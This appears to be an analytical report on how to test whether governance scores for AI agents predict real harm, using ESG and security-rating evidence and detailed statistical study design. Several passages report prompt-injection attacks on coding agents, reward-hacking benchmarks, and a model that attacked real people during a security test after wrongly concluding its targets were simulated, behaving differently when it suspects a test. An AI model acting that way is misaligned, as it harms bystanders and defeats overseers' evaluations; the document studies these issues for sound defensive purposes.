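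The new version reaches a different conclusion about whether the promises come true. Aspirations from the latest four years do predict current results, and the more recent ones predict them better. The link is clearest for green investment, weaker for direct carbon emissions, and mostly absent for privacy, labour practices and business ethics. The most serious challenge to the 2022 finding therefore came from the same two researchers, who now argue that the ratings identify companies that are starting to improve. They say explicitly that they aren't criticising the ratings.

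I.e. the finding that the ratings reward promises has survived, but the finding that the promises are empty has not.

In the new result, some of the difference between old and recent promises could come from differences in the companies tested. Companies joined the database at different times, starting with the largest, so the test of 15-year-old promises uses a smaller and different group of companies from the test of last year's. The category of promises also includes actions, such as safety training and taking part in an emissions trading scheme, even if they don't reduce harm by themselves.

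Bams and van der Kroft checked their two scores against US environmental records. Companies with better result scores had lower toxic releases and fewer fines. Aspiration scores had no link to toxic releases, but they were higher at companies with larger fines, possibly because companies write new policies after they get into trouble. If vendors of AI agents do this too, a long list of safety policies could be a sign of recent problems.

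Promises can also lose any predictive value they had once they earn points. *ESG Ratings Management* (Cornaggia and Cornaggia, 2024) examined a leading ESG rater's decision to give certain criteria more emphasis in its model. Companies' reported performance on those criteria improved within the same month, too fast for most real changes, and the study found no evidence that the reported improvements predicted real changes later. A rater that finds a useful indicator in old data should therefore test it again after publishing the weights.

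### Security ratings, questionnaires and breaches

Security ratings are closer to agent scores, and some of them need no cooperation from the rated organisation. In *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach*, Liu, Sarabi and colleagues (2015) collected 258 features that anyone could measure from outside an organisation's network. Some were signs of poor management, such as misconfigured servers, and others were signs that something had already gone wrong, such as spam or phishing from the organisation's own addresses. They trained a statistical model on these features and tested it against reports of more than 1,000 security incidents from mid-2013 to the end of 2014. The model flagged 90% of the organisations that had an incident and 10% of those that didn't.

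This is a good result for a method that needs no input from the organisation, but it would still produce many false alarms. If 1% of 10,000 organisations had a breach, the model would flag 90 of the 100 victims but also 990 of the 9,900 others, so only about one in 12 flagged organisations would have been breached. The incidents also came from public reports, which leave out breaches that nobody discovered or disclosed. Finally, the tested model was fitted to breach data, unlike most commercial scores and all the agent scores described so far.

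The public learns of most evidence on commercial security ratings from the companies that sell them. SecurityScorecard has advertised that organisations it grades F are 13.8 times as likely to have a breach as those it grades A. Bitsight has publicised an analysis in which the insurance broker Marsh McLennan found a statistically significant link between Bitsight's ratings and security incidents. Both findings are plausible, given what Liu and colleagues found. But readers can't tell from a ratio such as 13.8 how often A-rated organisations have breaches, and neither company would have had much reason to publicise a failure.

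In *Using Data to Prioritize Cybersecurity Investments* (2023), Marsh McLennan also compared its clients' answers to a security questionnaire with their later insurance claims. Organisations that said they used automated hardening, which applies secure settings to servers and other systems, were about six times less likely to have an incident. Those that said they used multifactor authentication, which insurers had been insisting on, were only about 1.4 times less likely to have one, and it helped only if they used it everywhere that mattered.

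So self-reported answers can predict outcomes. These answers had two advantages over a typical vendor's security page. They covered specific controls already in place, and the person answering knew that an insurer might cancel the policy over a false answer, as Travelers tried to do in Illinois. The sample included only organisations that used this broker. Those with automated hardening may also have had larger security teams, so the hardening probably doesn't explain all of the sixfold difference.

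### Do past failures predict better than policies?

Together, these studies suggest that raters should trust measured features and past failures more than policies and promises. I think this is broadly right, with some important exceptions.

Some ratings did track outcomes, including Marsh McLennan's questionnaire and parts of the KLD data. Companies that KLD credited with a strength for well-run property and equipment went on to have fewer major spills, and those with a strength for "communications" had lower penalties. *Effectiveness of the KLD Social Ratings as a Measure of Workforce Diversity* reports that KLD's ratings of diversity and corporate governance predicted later performance, and that past performance didn't entirely explain this. KLD's analysts may have been better at judging management in those areas than in environmental ones.

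There are also several ways in which past failures could look like better predictors than they are.

Company size is the simplest alternative explanation for a link between ratings and outcomes. A large company has more factories that can pollute, more servers to attack and more journalists watching it, so it tends to have more recorded failures and more later ones. Chatterji and colleagues adjusted for sales and assets, but a SecurityScorecard customer who sees only the ratio of F to A can't tell how much of it comes from size. Industry can mislead in the same way, since a chemical company will have more toxic releases than a software company however well each is run.

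Differences in detection are harder to deal with. A regulator that has fined a company once may inspect it more often, and will then find more violations, even if the company is no worse than its neighbours. Good controls can look worse than they are because they reveal more failures. Suppose two shops use refund agents that each make 8 wrongful refunds per 1,000 requests. One shop logs every action and finds all 8, while the other keeps poor logs and finds 2. In a study that relied on the shops' own counts, better logging would appear to quadruple the number of wrongful refunds. The same effect could hide a real benefit from some of the policies that seem to do nothing.

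Past failures also predict future ones well only if what is being rated stays much the same, as a factory's equipment usually does from one year to the next. For an agent whose model changes often, a new test of the current version may be a better guide than a long history, although these studies can't establish whether it is.

### The evidence for agent scores

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to compare a governance score with the harm that deployed agents later caused. The closest is Bousetouane's test of the ProofAgent Index, in which the full index had an accuracy ratio of 0.97 and the behaviour score alone had a ratio of 1. Both figures are higher than S&P's, but they aren't comparable because S&P's ratings were tested on predicting real-world events a year ahead, while the index was tested only on predicting further exchanges from the same test software.

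The gap between 0.97 and 1 fits the pattern in the older ratings, but it comes from a single tied pair, so it is weak evidence.

Existing incident records can't easily be used to test AIRQ scores. Adversa AI calculated the scores using published attacks, so checking them against the same attacks would partly compare the scores with their own inputs. KLD's concern rating for regulatory problems raises the same issue, which is why Chatterji and colleagues compared each rating with penalties from later years and accounted for earlier ones. A fair test of AIRQ would have to freeze the scores on a given date and count only later incidents.

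Until someone compares agent governance scores with outcomes, the older evidence gives some reason to doubt the 40 points that the refund agent got for its vendor's unverified claims, since promises and policies did worst in the ESG studies. The rater found no outside test for prompt injection, the indicator most like the measurements that did well.

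## Running a validation study on AI agents

Raters could find out whether their scores work in months, rather than waiting years for incident records. An independent team could run the same safety tests on several dozen scored agents and check whether those with higher scores did less harm. For refund agents, the testers would count completed wrongful refunds per 1,000 test requests. Tests are only a substitute for live use, so a good result would still need to be confirmed with buyers' logs.

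### Fixing the scores, versions and plan

The organiser should draw the agents at random from a public list, taking a set number from each model family and product type. AIRQ could supply the list, since Tech Times' *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (2026) describes its 100 agents as production agents. Volunteers would be a poor sample because vendors that expect a bad result would not take part. If every agent scored between 70 and 80, even a valid score would be unlikely to separate the safer ones from the rest.

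Before testing starts, the rater freezes the scores by saving every indicator value and total in a dated file. Otherwise, a rater who hears that a highly rated agent has done badly could find a reason to revise its score. The rater can publish the file's hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file, without revealing the scores.

The organiser also records each agent's version, model, tools, permissions and settings. These details go out of date quickly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, used prompt injections to attack two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Trajectory Labs tested the latest public versions as of 17 July 2026. By the time Anthropic published the results on 7 August, OpenAI had released a new version of one of the safeguards in the test.

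Trajectory Labs also used its own software to connect both products to a browser, which left out the safeguards in the two companies' browser extensions. Anthropic therefore says the results measure the underlying model rather than every safeguard a customer might have. Omitting safeguards would be a serious flaw in a study of governance scores, which should test each agent with the controls counted in its score.

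A vendor can update an online agent without telling anyone. Testers can catch some of these changes by repeating a small, fixed set of harmless tasks throughout the study. The organiser should decide in advance what to do if an agent changes, such as using only the results from before the change.

That decision belongs in an analysis plan, which the organiser publishes before the first test. The plan lists the agents, the outcome, the number of runs and the calculations. It must also include rules for excluding runs. A refund agent that can't reach the payment system makes no wrongful refunds, so counting its failed runs could make it look perfectly safe. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, the study that reruns agents to see whether their scores hold, excluded runs that failed for reasons such as exhausted credit or a failed sandbox. An organiser who made such exclusions after seeing the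 results could change the validation study's conclusion.

### What testers and vendors should know

The testers should work for neither the rater nor any of the vendors, and the vendors shouldn't see the test scenarios. A vendor that has seen the test attacks can block those and still be vulnerable to others.

Anthropic describes a way to check whether an improvement extends beyond the attacks used to make it. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked auto mode, a Claude Code feature in which software approves or blocks each action instead of asking the user. Apollo shared some of its successful attacks with Anthropic, which then improved the feature. Apollo then tried a second set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The improved version stopped about half of the attacks that the earlier version missed, and missed about 2% of those that the earlier version stopped. Results on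 the unseen set are much better evidence of a general improvement than results on the shared set.

Testers shouldn't know the governance scores. Someone who knows that an agent scored 30 may try harder to break it, or be quicker to call an ambiguous payment a failure. Either would make the score look more predictive than it is. The product is harder to hide than the score because its interface or writing style may reveal it. The organiser can reduce the problem by giving every agent the same number of attempts, running them automatically, and removing product names from the logs before anyone grades them.

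### Existing tests that could supply the outcome

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI security company Gray Swan, is probably the best existing starting point for a validation study. Gray Swan had published 78 model reports and 17 benchmarks by early December 2026. It keeps the test items private and says it publishes every result. One benchmark measures reward hacking, which here means cheating to complete an ordinary task. Its score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Another benchmark covers prompt injection.

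The results vary enough to be useful. In the newest reports, reward-hacking rates range from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, also reports that models differ widely in how they behave as agents and that open-weight models, which anyone can download, do worst. In Gray Swan's public competitions, people attack models without being told which ones they are.

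Gray Swan rates models, so two refund agents built on the same model would get the same result even if only one required human approval. The study's organiser would need Gray Swan, or someone using similar scenarios, to test the complete products.

The same applies to PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, which attacks models during long business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and checks whether the attacker could steal data or manipulate a system, both harms that a company would care about. PromptArmor sells security services and advertises the benchmark's high attack success rates, so its scenarios may be much harder than what most agents will face. Hard scenarios can still rank agents well, but their success rates would be a poor forecast of how often attacks succeed against deployed agents.

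The Artificial Analysis Safety Index would be the wrong outcome measure for this study, despite its name. According to Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), which launched the index on 1 December, it combines five evaluations of whether models refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, and leaves malicious tool calls to a future version. A refund request is harmless, so an agent could score perfectly on this index and still pay the wrong person. We would therefore learn almost nothing about a governance score if it didn't correlate with the index.

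### How repeatable the tests are

An agent may pass a test on one run and fail it on the next. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* tested five agent configurations on 50 professional tasks, with each configuration attempting every task five times under identical conditions. Depending on the configuration, between 18% and 46% of the tasks received scores in more than one band (pass, partial or fail) across the five attempts.

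The 46% came from Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 50 tasks sampled at random from a set of 87. In a separate round of repeats with the same configuration, only 25.3% of the 87 tasks changed band. Five runs evidently weren't enough to measure even the instability reliably.

The same study checked whether recorded passes were valid. A valid pass had to meet four conditions: the benchmark's own grading code gave the same result again, the agent had worked out the answer instead of copying or inventing it, the agent's report of success was true, and the result was stable. Only 19 of 84 passes (22.6%) met all four. On a second benchmark, 76 of 180 did (42.2%).

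These tests measured ability, so the percentages don't apply to safety tests, but an agent can also pass a safety test for the wrong reason. If the refund agent never opens the email that contains the attack, it will pass without having resisted anything. Testers should count a pass only if they can confirm from the logs that the agent read the attack and could have carried it out.

An agent's total score can be stable even when its results on single tasks are not. In the same study, the changes mostly cancelled out, and the average over all tasks rose by no more than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. The validation study should therefore compare totals over many scenarios.

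It also helps to spend the budget on more scenarios rather than more repeats. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the variance was 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 between repeats of the same task. The variance of an average over *s* scenarios with *m* runs each is:

$$\frac{0.143}{s} + \frac{0.040}{s \times m}$$

The square root of this is the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the average. For 300 runs, it works out as follows:

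| How testers divide 300 runs | Standard error, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 30 scenarios, 10 runs each | 7.0 |
| 60 scenarios, 5 runs each | 5.0 |
| 150 scenarios, 2 runs each | 3.3 |
| 300 scenarios, 1 run each | 2.5 |

The advantage of using more scenarios, rather than more runs of each, is smaller when every agent faces the same scenarios, because a hard scenario then lowers every agent's result. I would still choose 150 scenarios with two runs each over 60 with five. The second run lets testers measure how much the results vary.

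### Agents that may recognise a test

Repeating a test won't help if the agent behaves differently because it is being tested. Testers can look for signs of this in the reasoning an agent writes as it works, but they can't count on finding them. The UK government's AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

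A model can also mistake real people for part of a test. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the task during an AISI security test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently used invalid reasoning to conclude that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

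Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A validation study should do the same, since a deployed agent could mistake a real customer for a simulated one. Good behaviour is harder to interpret. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation.

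Testers can check whether an agent behaves differently when it recognises a test by writing each scenario in two versions. One has obvious signs of a test, such as a customer called Test User, and the other is based on a real email with the personal details changed. If an agent makes wrongful refunds in 1% of the obvious tests and 4% of the realistic ones, the study should use only the 4% figure. The comparison won't catch an agent that recognises both versions as tests, so testers should also hide the attacks among many ordinary requests.

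Recognising a test will probably improve some agents' results more than others, depending on the model, so it could change the ranking as well as the scores. Agents built on the newest models could look safer than they are.

### How measurement error hides a real link

Errors in the score and errors in the test both make the link between them look weaker. If the errors are random and independent of each other, a standard formula gives the correlation we should expect to see:

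$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{R_{\text{score}} \times R_{\text{test}}}$$

Suppose the true correlation between governance and safe behaviour is 0.6. On a scale from 0 to 1, we can use 0.54 as the reliability of a single rater's score. This is the average correlation between ESG agencies, as there is no equivalent figure for agent raters. If we assume the test has a reliability of 0.7, the expected correlation is 0.6 × √(0.54 × 0.7), or about 0.37.

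With 30 agents, the study would have only about an even chance of detecting this link, meaning that a 95% interval for the correlation would exclude zero. Half of all such studies would fail to find a link that exists. The number of agents needed for an 80% chance, the usual target, is approximately:

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 + 0.84}{\operatorname{arctanh}(r_{\text{observed}})}\right)^2 + 3$$

This gives about 56 agents. The organiser can reduce the number by measuring more accurately. If *k* raters score every agent independently, the reliability of their average is:

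$$R_k = \frac{k \times R}{1 + (k-1) \times R}$$

If three raters each have a reliability of 0.54, their average has a reliability of 0.78 by the Spearman-Brown formula. By the same formula, doubling the number of comparable scenarios in a test would raise its reliability from 0.7 to 0.82.

| Design | Expected correlation | Agents needed |
|---|---|---|
| One rater | 0.37 | 56 |
| One rater, test twice as long | 0.40 | 47 |
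| Three raters | 0.44 | 38 |
| Three raters, test twice as long | 0.48 | 32 |

Having three raters score each of 38 agents would take 114 ratings, compared with 56 if one rater scored each of 56 agents. But at 300 test runs per agent, testing 18 fewer agents saves 5,400 runs.

All these figures depend on the guess of 0.6. If the true correlation is 0.4, a study with one rater needs about 128 agents. The formulas also assume that the agents are independent and that their results follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution. Harm rates often don't, because many agents will have rates close to zero and a few will have much higher ones. The organiser can correlate ranks instead, and should use a pilot study to check that the agents' results differ at all.

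The pilot can also provide an estimate of the test's reliability to replace the guess of 0.7. Testers divide the scenarios at random into two halves and correlate the agents' results on the two halves. A correlation of 0.54 implies a reliability of 0.7 for the whole test. This method doesn't capture differences between test teams, so having a second team test the agents with its own scenarios would give a more realistic figure.

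After the study, the organiser can reverse the formula to estimate the true correlation. But the correction should remove only the errors in the test, because a buyer uses the score with all its errors. In this example, the correlation that matters to a buyer, between one rater's score and actual safety, is 0.6 × √0.54, or 0.44.

### What zero failures can prove

Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. Anthropic reports that none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models running in auto mode. If these had been 720 independent trials, we could be 95% confident that the true success rate was below about 0.4%.

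But ten runs of one scenario aren't ten independent trials. If an attack either always works on an agent or never does, the last nine runs add nothing to the first. We then have only 72 pieces of evidence, and the upper limit is:

$$1 - 0.05^{1/72} \approx 4.1\%$$

The right limit is between 0.4% and 4%, depending on how alike the repeats are. 4% is the cautious choice without the results of individual runs from an agent that sometimes failed.

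The usual textbook interval is useless when a test records no failures, because it estimates the margin of error from the observed failure rate and so gives a margin of zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, a 2025 position paper, warns against such intervals for small tests. Treating repeated runs of the same item as independent is a separate mistake. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for analysing evaluations, cites Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) for the finding that correct standard errors can be more than three times the usual ones when tests repeat items. If each item were run ten times with identical results, the factor would be √10, about 3.2.

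Even 72 may overstate the number of independent tests, because different scenarios can contain essentially the same attack. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) warns that a large collection of successful attacks may be one attack repeated. If the 72 scenarios used only 12 distinct techniques, counting techniques instead of scenarios would put the upper limit at 22%. Testers should therefore report how many distinct techniques they used.

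All these limits apply only to attacks like the ones in the test. Trajectory Labs had developed its attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so nobody had adapted them to the products in the test, as a determined attacker would. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, asked for more independent confirmation. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that within three weeks of the announcement, a security researcher had published a different attack that worked in most of a handful of runs. That doesn't contradict the zero out of 720, which was not an estimate for all possible attacks.

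### Comparing the score with a simple guess

A score that correlates strongly with harm in the study may still be useless to a buyer if it only reflects which model an agent runs on. Nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues catalogued rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini. For example, agents built on a hypothetical model X might score better and do less harm because X's developer supplies both a safer model and good documents that vendors can reuse.

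| Agent | Model | Governance score | Harmful actions per 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | 70 | 2 |
| 2 | X | 75 | 3 |
| 3 | X | 80 | 2 |
| 4 | Y | 50 | 8 |
| 5 | Y | 55 | 9 |
| 6 | Y | 60 | 8 |

The correlation between score and harm is −0.91 across all agents, but exactly zero among agents on the same model. A buyer could therefore predict harm just as well without the score, by asking which model each agent uses.

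Product type causes the same problem. Tech Times reports that coding and computer-use agents were the most exposed in AIRQ. If those agents also do worst in the tests, AIRQ scores will appear to predict harm even if they don't distinguish safer coding agents from riskier ones.

The organiser should predict each agent's result twice, first from model family and product type alone, then with the governance score added. Each prediction should use data from all the other agents, so that it isn't tested on the data that produced it. If adding the score doesn't reduce the average error, buyers learn nothing from it that they couldn't learn from a product page. A stricter comparison would replace model family with the exact model's results from Gray Swan, which are already public.

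Comparing agents only within the same family and product type requires more agents. If family and type account for half of the real differences between agents in both governance and safety, controlling for them removes that half but none of the measurement error. Reliability then falls from 0.54 to 0.37 for the governance score and from 0.7 to 0.54 for the safety test. The expected correlation drops to 0.27, even if the true correlation within each group is 0.6. With three families and three product types, the study would need about 112 agents with one rater, which is more than AIRQ covers, or about 66 with three raters.

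An organiser who can't include that many could study a single group, such as customer service agents that all run on the same model. The result would apply only to that group, but it would answer a question that a buyer with a shortlist is likely to have.

### Deciding in advance what counts as failure

A study that finds no clear link can mean that the score doesn't work or that the study was too small. Unless the organiser has drawn the line beforehand, the rater will always be able to blame the study. With 56 agents and a single rater, the plan might say:

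| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The whole 95% interval is above 0 | The score is related to safety |
| The whole 95% interval is below 0.3 | The score has failed |
| Anything else | The study can't decide |

Here a positive correlation means agents with higher scores did less harm. The threshold of 0.3 corresponds to a true correlation of about 0.49 under the earlier assumptions. Someone else could reasonably choose a different threshold, as long as they choose it before seeing the data.

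With 56 agents, a correlation of at least about 0.27 would meet the first condition, and one below about 0.04 would meet the second. If the score is worthless, the study has only a 62% chance of showing it. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 85 agents, so a small study has a good chance of ending in "can't decide" even when the score is worthless.

Even a positive result would be imprecise. With 56 agents and an observed correlation of 0.37, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.12 to 0.58. The rater could conclude that higher scores go with less harm, but could not estimate precisely how much less.

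The plan should add a second condition for recommending the score to buyers, for instance that it reduce the average prediction error by at least 5% compared with predictions from model family and product type alone. A score that meets only the first condition is valid in a sense, but buyers don't need to pay for it because they can predict almost as well without it.

### Switching one control on and off

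An experiment on a single agent can show whether a control prevents harm. Testers run the refund agent with its prompt injection filter on and with it off, and leave everything else unchanged, so the model, vendor and instructions can't explain a difference in the results. Comparing different agents can't show this, because vendors that add such a filter probably do other things well too. Bousetouane's comparison of weak and strong set-ups changed instructions, tools and guardrails together, so it couldn't isolate the effect of any one of them.

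Suppose the testers run 100 scenarios, each once with the filter on and once with it off, in random order. The agent makes a wrongful refund only with the filter off in 12 scenarios, and only with it on in 2. The other 86 come out the same both ways. If the filter made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would occur only about 1.3% of the time. These 14 scenarios are enough for a fairly clear answer because each was run both ways.

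Trajectory Labs' results include a comparison of this kind for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% of the time with Codex's automatic review on, so the review appears to have prevented about 69% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Anthropic, which paid for the test, competes with OpenAI and had no reason to overstate how well Codex's safeguard works. The 720 attempts again came from only 72 scenarios, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

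The same test can't show whether auto mode protects Claude Code from prompt injection. With no additional safeguards, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, on average. If that covers the same three models, 2 of 2,160 attempts succeeded. Auto mode reduced this to zero, but there was almost nothing for it to prevent. A test of a control needs scenarios hard enough that the agent fails some of them without it.

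Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than an experiment because users chose their own mode, and users who chose auto mode may have had different tasks. The safety system may also have flagged more harmless sessions in one mode than the other.

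Controls can also overlap, so the effect of one depends on which others are active. Suppose the refund agent's filter and its human approver each catch 90% of wrongful refunds, independently. Out of 100 attempts, 1 gets past both. Switching off the filter alone raises this to 10, and switching off both raises it to 100. The filter therefore prevents 9 wrongful refunds if the approver is present and 90 if not. Testers can measure this by running all four combinations of the two controls. A rater who gives the filter a fixed number of points has to decide which configuration those points describe.

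The experiment should also measure useful work, since a filter that blocked every refund would prevent all the wrongful ones but also deny the legitimate ones. EconoTimes' *Multi-CaMeL Records 0% Attack Success in AI Agent Benchmark* (2026) reports that a safeguard for groups of agents stopped every attack in one benchmark. In another, average task success was 3.2 percentage points lower with this safeguard than when each agent had its own. Testers of the refund agent should count how many customers entitled to a refund received one.

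Human approval is harder to test than software because people get tired. In another Anthropic study, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks and had to approve an agent's actions. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

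The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have cared less than a shop employee would about the shop's money. Still, a validation study that gave a fresh, attentive person ten refunds to approve would probably make human approval look much more effective than it is. The person in the study should handle as many requests per hour as the shop's real approver does, and wrongful requests should be about as rare as they are at the shop.

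## Publishing a score and keeping it accurate

A validation study can show buyers how well a rater's scores work in general. Someone buying the refund agent also needs to know what its score of 60 is based on and whether that score still applies to the product being sold. A rater can fit both pieces of information on one page.

### A one-page report

Suppose the rater has now tested the refund agent's sandbox and found that it works, so the vendor's word is the only evidence for just the log's 10 points. The report might look like this:

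| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent | Refund agent, release 4.2, with a named model version |
| Settings | Human approval on for refunds above $100 |
| Tools | Email, order records, refunds |
| Use | Refund requests that arrive by email |
| Score | 60 out of 100 |
| Range | 40 to 90 |
| Self-reported points | 10 of 60 (17%) |
| Disclosure | Vendor described the sandbox and the log, but published no outside test |
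| Controls | Sandbox passed. Approval worked, but the shop can switch it off. Log not checked |
| Tested behaviour | 8 wrongful refunds in 1,000 ordinary requests (95% interval 4 to 16). Prompt injection not tested |
| Who paid | A pool of buyers, which also chose the tester |
| Rated on | 1 December 2026 |
| Expires | 1 March 2027, or earlier if the agent changes |
| Past scores | Link to dated copies |

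The bottom of the range is the score if the log doesn't exist and a stricter rater gives human approval 1 instead of 2. Each of these lowers the score by 10 points. The top is the score if a good outside test exists that the rater didn't find, which would add 30 points. Other reasonable weights would widen the range. It already runs from below a C to an A, so the report leaves out the letter grade.

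Disclosure, controls and tested behaviour have separate rows because a better security page would improve the disclosure row without preventing any wrongful refunds. Tested behaviour needs separate results for ordinary requests and for attacks, because a buyer who saw only the 8 in 1,000 figure might assume that it covered both. Stanford HAI reports that several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" safety ratings on the AILuminate benchmark under standard use, but every model tested did worse under deliberate attack.

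### How a score goes stale

The report describes release 4.2 with certain settings, and the vendor can change either the next day. Adversa AI sets a quarterly minimum for updates because agents' memory, plugins and connections to other systems change quickly. A fixed schedule will still miss a change made the day after a rating, so some changes should trigger a new rating immediately.

| Change | Example | What to repeat |
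|---|---|---|
| Model | The vendor switches to a newer model | All behaviour tests |
| Instructions | A new prompt tells the agent to settle complaints quickly | All behaviour tests |
| Tools | The agent can now edit delivery addresses | Sandbox and attack tests, plus tests of the new tool |
| Permissions | The limit for refunds without approval rises from $100 to $500 | Approval test and wrongful refund count |
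| Defaults | New customers get the agent with approval switched off | The whole rating |
| Safeguards | The vendor replaces its prompt injection filter | Attack tests and wrongful refund count |
| New evidence | A researcher publishes an attack that works | Every indicator the attack affects |

Switching to a better model can also leave an agent's existing score too low, so vendors have some reason to report changes. They have less reason to report a looser default. The rating contract should therefore require vendors to report every change on the list, and the rater should mark the score "under review" until the new tests are finished.

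Sometimes the vendor won't know about a change either, because another company supplies the model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* found that six of the 13 developers it scored, including Amazon, Meta and xAI, disclosed no protocol for numbering and retiring model versions. All 13 published a change log, but without a clear protocol it may be hard to tell which version an agent is using.

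### Choosing random re-tests

Random re-tests can catch changes that nobody reports. Suppose a rater lists 100 agents, 20 of which can move money or delete records, and can run an average of five re-tests a month. Each month, it could give each of those 20 a 10% chance of selection and each of the other 80 a 3.75% chance. Over a year, about 72% of the riskier agents and 37% of the others would be re-tested at least once.

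An agent should remain eligible for random re-testing after it has been re-tested. Otherwise its vendor would know it could relax a setting for a while without being caught. Re-tests that follow a complaint are also useful, but they should be counted separately.

When the rater reports the results, it also has to adjust for agents' unequal chances of being re-tested. Suppose 6 of 24 re-tests of riskier agents reveal an outdated score, as do 3 of 36 re-tests of other agents. The raw share is 9 of 60, or 15%. But riskier agents make up only a fifth of the list, so the best estimate for the whole list is 0.2 × 25% + 0.8 × 8.3%, or about 12%.

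A rater can also use these results to set expiry dates instead of guessing. If 10% of agents change enough each month to make their scores wrong, about 73% of scores will still be right after three months (0.9³) and 28% after a year. A rater that wants at least 80% of its scores to be right on the day they expire would have to make them expire after two months.

### Comparing one edition with the next

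Buyers and regulators will want to know whether agents are getting safer, and will probably compare average scores from one edition to the next, which can be misleading. The Foundation Model Transparency Index's average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, mostly because the researchers changed which companies they scored. Stanford HAI nevertheless lists the fall under the heading that AI companies "grew less transparent".

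| Companies | 2024 average | 2025 average |
|---|---|---|
| All companies in that edition | 57.9 | 40.7 |
| Scored in only one of the two editions | About 63 (5 companies) | 21.5 (4 companies) |
| Scored in both editions | About 55 (9 companies) | 49 (the same 9) |
| Wrote their own reports for both editions | About 56 (7 companies) | 54 (the same 7) |

The average score for all companies fell by about 17 points, but for the nine companies in both editions it fell by only about 6. The other 11 points, roughly two-thirds of the fall, came from five fairly open companies leaving and four secretive ones (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) joining.

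A change in how the researchers gathered information explains some of the remaining 6 points. For *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), every company wrote its own report and could publish new information in it, which raised the average score by 14.2 points. In 2025, Anthropic and Mistral didn't write reports, so the researchers searched for public information themselves. These two companies account for 42 of the roughly 55 points that the nine companies lost in total. But Mistral's drop from 55 to 18 probably includes a real loss of openness, since its main model was free to download in 2024 but not in 2025.

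The seven companies that wrote their own reports both times lost about 2 points on average. This small change is hard to interpret because only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same. The researchers wrote 55 new ones and adapted the other 36, making some stricter. For example, a company used to earn a point for clearly describing several things its model could do, but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have.

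Some companies became more secretive. OpenAI named its computing provider in 2024 but not in 2025, and AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data. Meta lost 29 points, while IBM gained 31. These individual changes are better evidence about disclosure than the average score, which could fall either because companies disclosed less or because the questions got harder.

The researchers could have separated the two by also scoring the returning companies' 2025 disclosures on the 2024 indicators. When a rater of agents changes its method, it should likewise score at least a random sample of agents under both methods. If 30 unchanged agents average 62 under the old method and 55 under the new one, the new method lowers scores by about 7 points, and readers can allow for that when they compare editions.

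A small revision to the scoring method can change an agent's score even if the agent stays the same. In version 2.2 of AIRQ, Adversa AI began dividing the weighted attack-surface rating by 5 instead of the 4 used in version 2.1. An agent with a weighted rating of 2.4 would therefore drop from 6.0 to 4.8 out of 10. Adversa AI documents this revision, but someone comparing two saved scores would need to know which version produced each.

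### Why raters must archive old scores

A rater can also apply a new method to its old scores, which makes them comparable with its new ones but replaces the scores buyers originally received. Berg, Fabisik and Sautner (2021) found in *Is History Repeating Itself?* that Refinitiv, a large ESG rater, had done this. They downloaded its scores for 2011 to 2017 in September 2018 and again, for the same companies and years, in September 2020. The median score was 18% lower in the second download. Only 70% of the scores in the top tenth of the first download were also in the top tenth of the second.

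In April 2020, Refinitiv announced a new method that used different weights for different industries and gave companies 0 instead of 0.5 when they left a yes-or-no item unreported. Both changes are defensible, but Refinitiv created a problem by applying them to past years and replacing the original scores.

The changes continued after the new method was in place. Berg, Fabisik and Sautner compared downloads taken six weeks apart, in February and March 2021, and found that 86% of the historical scores had changed, mostly by small amounts. The underlying data had changed for only 6% of companies, so most of the new scores came from differences in how Refinitiv combined the data.

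Rewriting made the scores look better at predicting stock returns. In the original data, companies' combined environmental and social scores had essentially no relationship with their later returns. In the rewritten data, a score one standard deviation higher went with returns 0.94 percentage points higher per year. Investors could not have earned that extra return by following the scores, because the rewritten scores didn't exist at the time.

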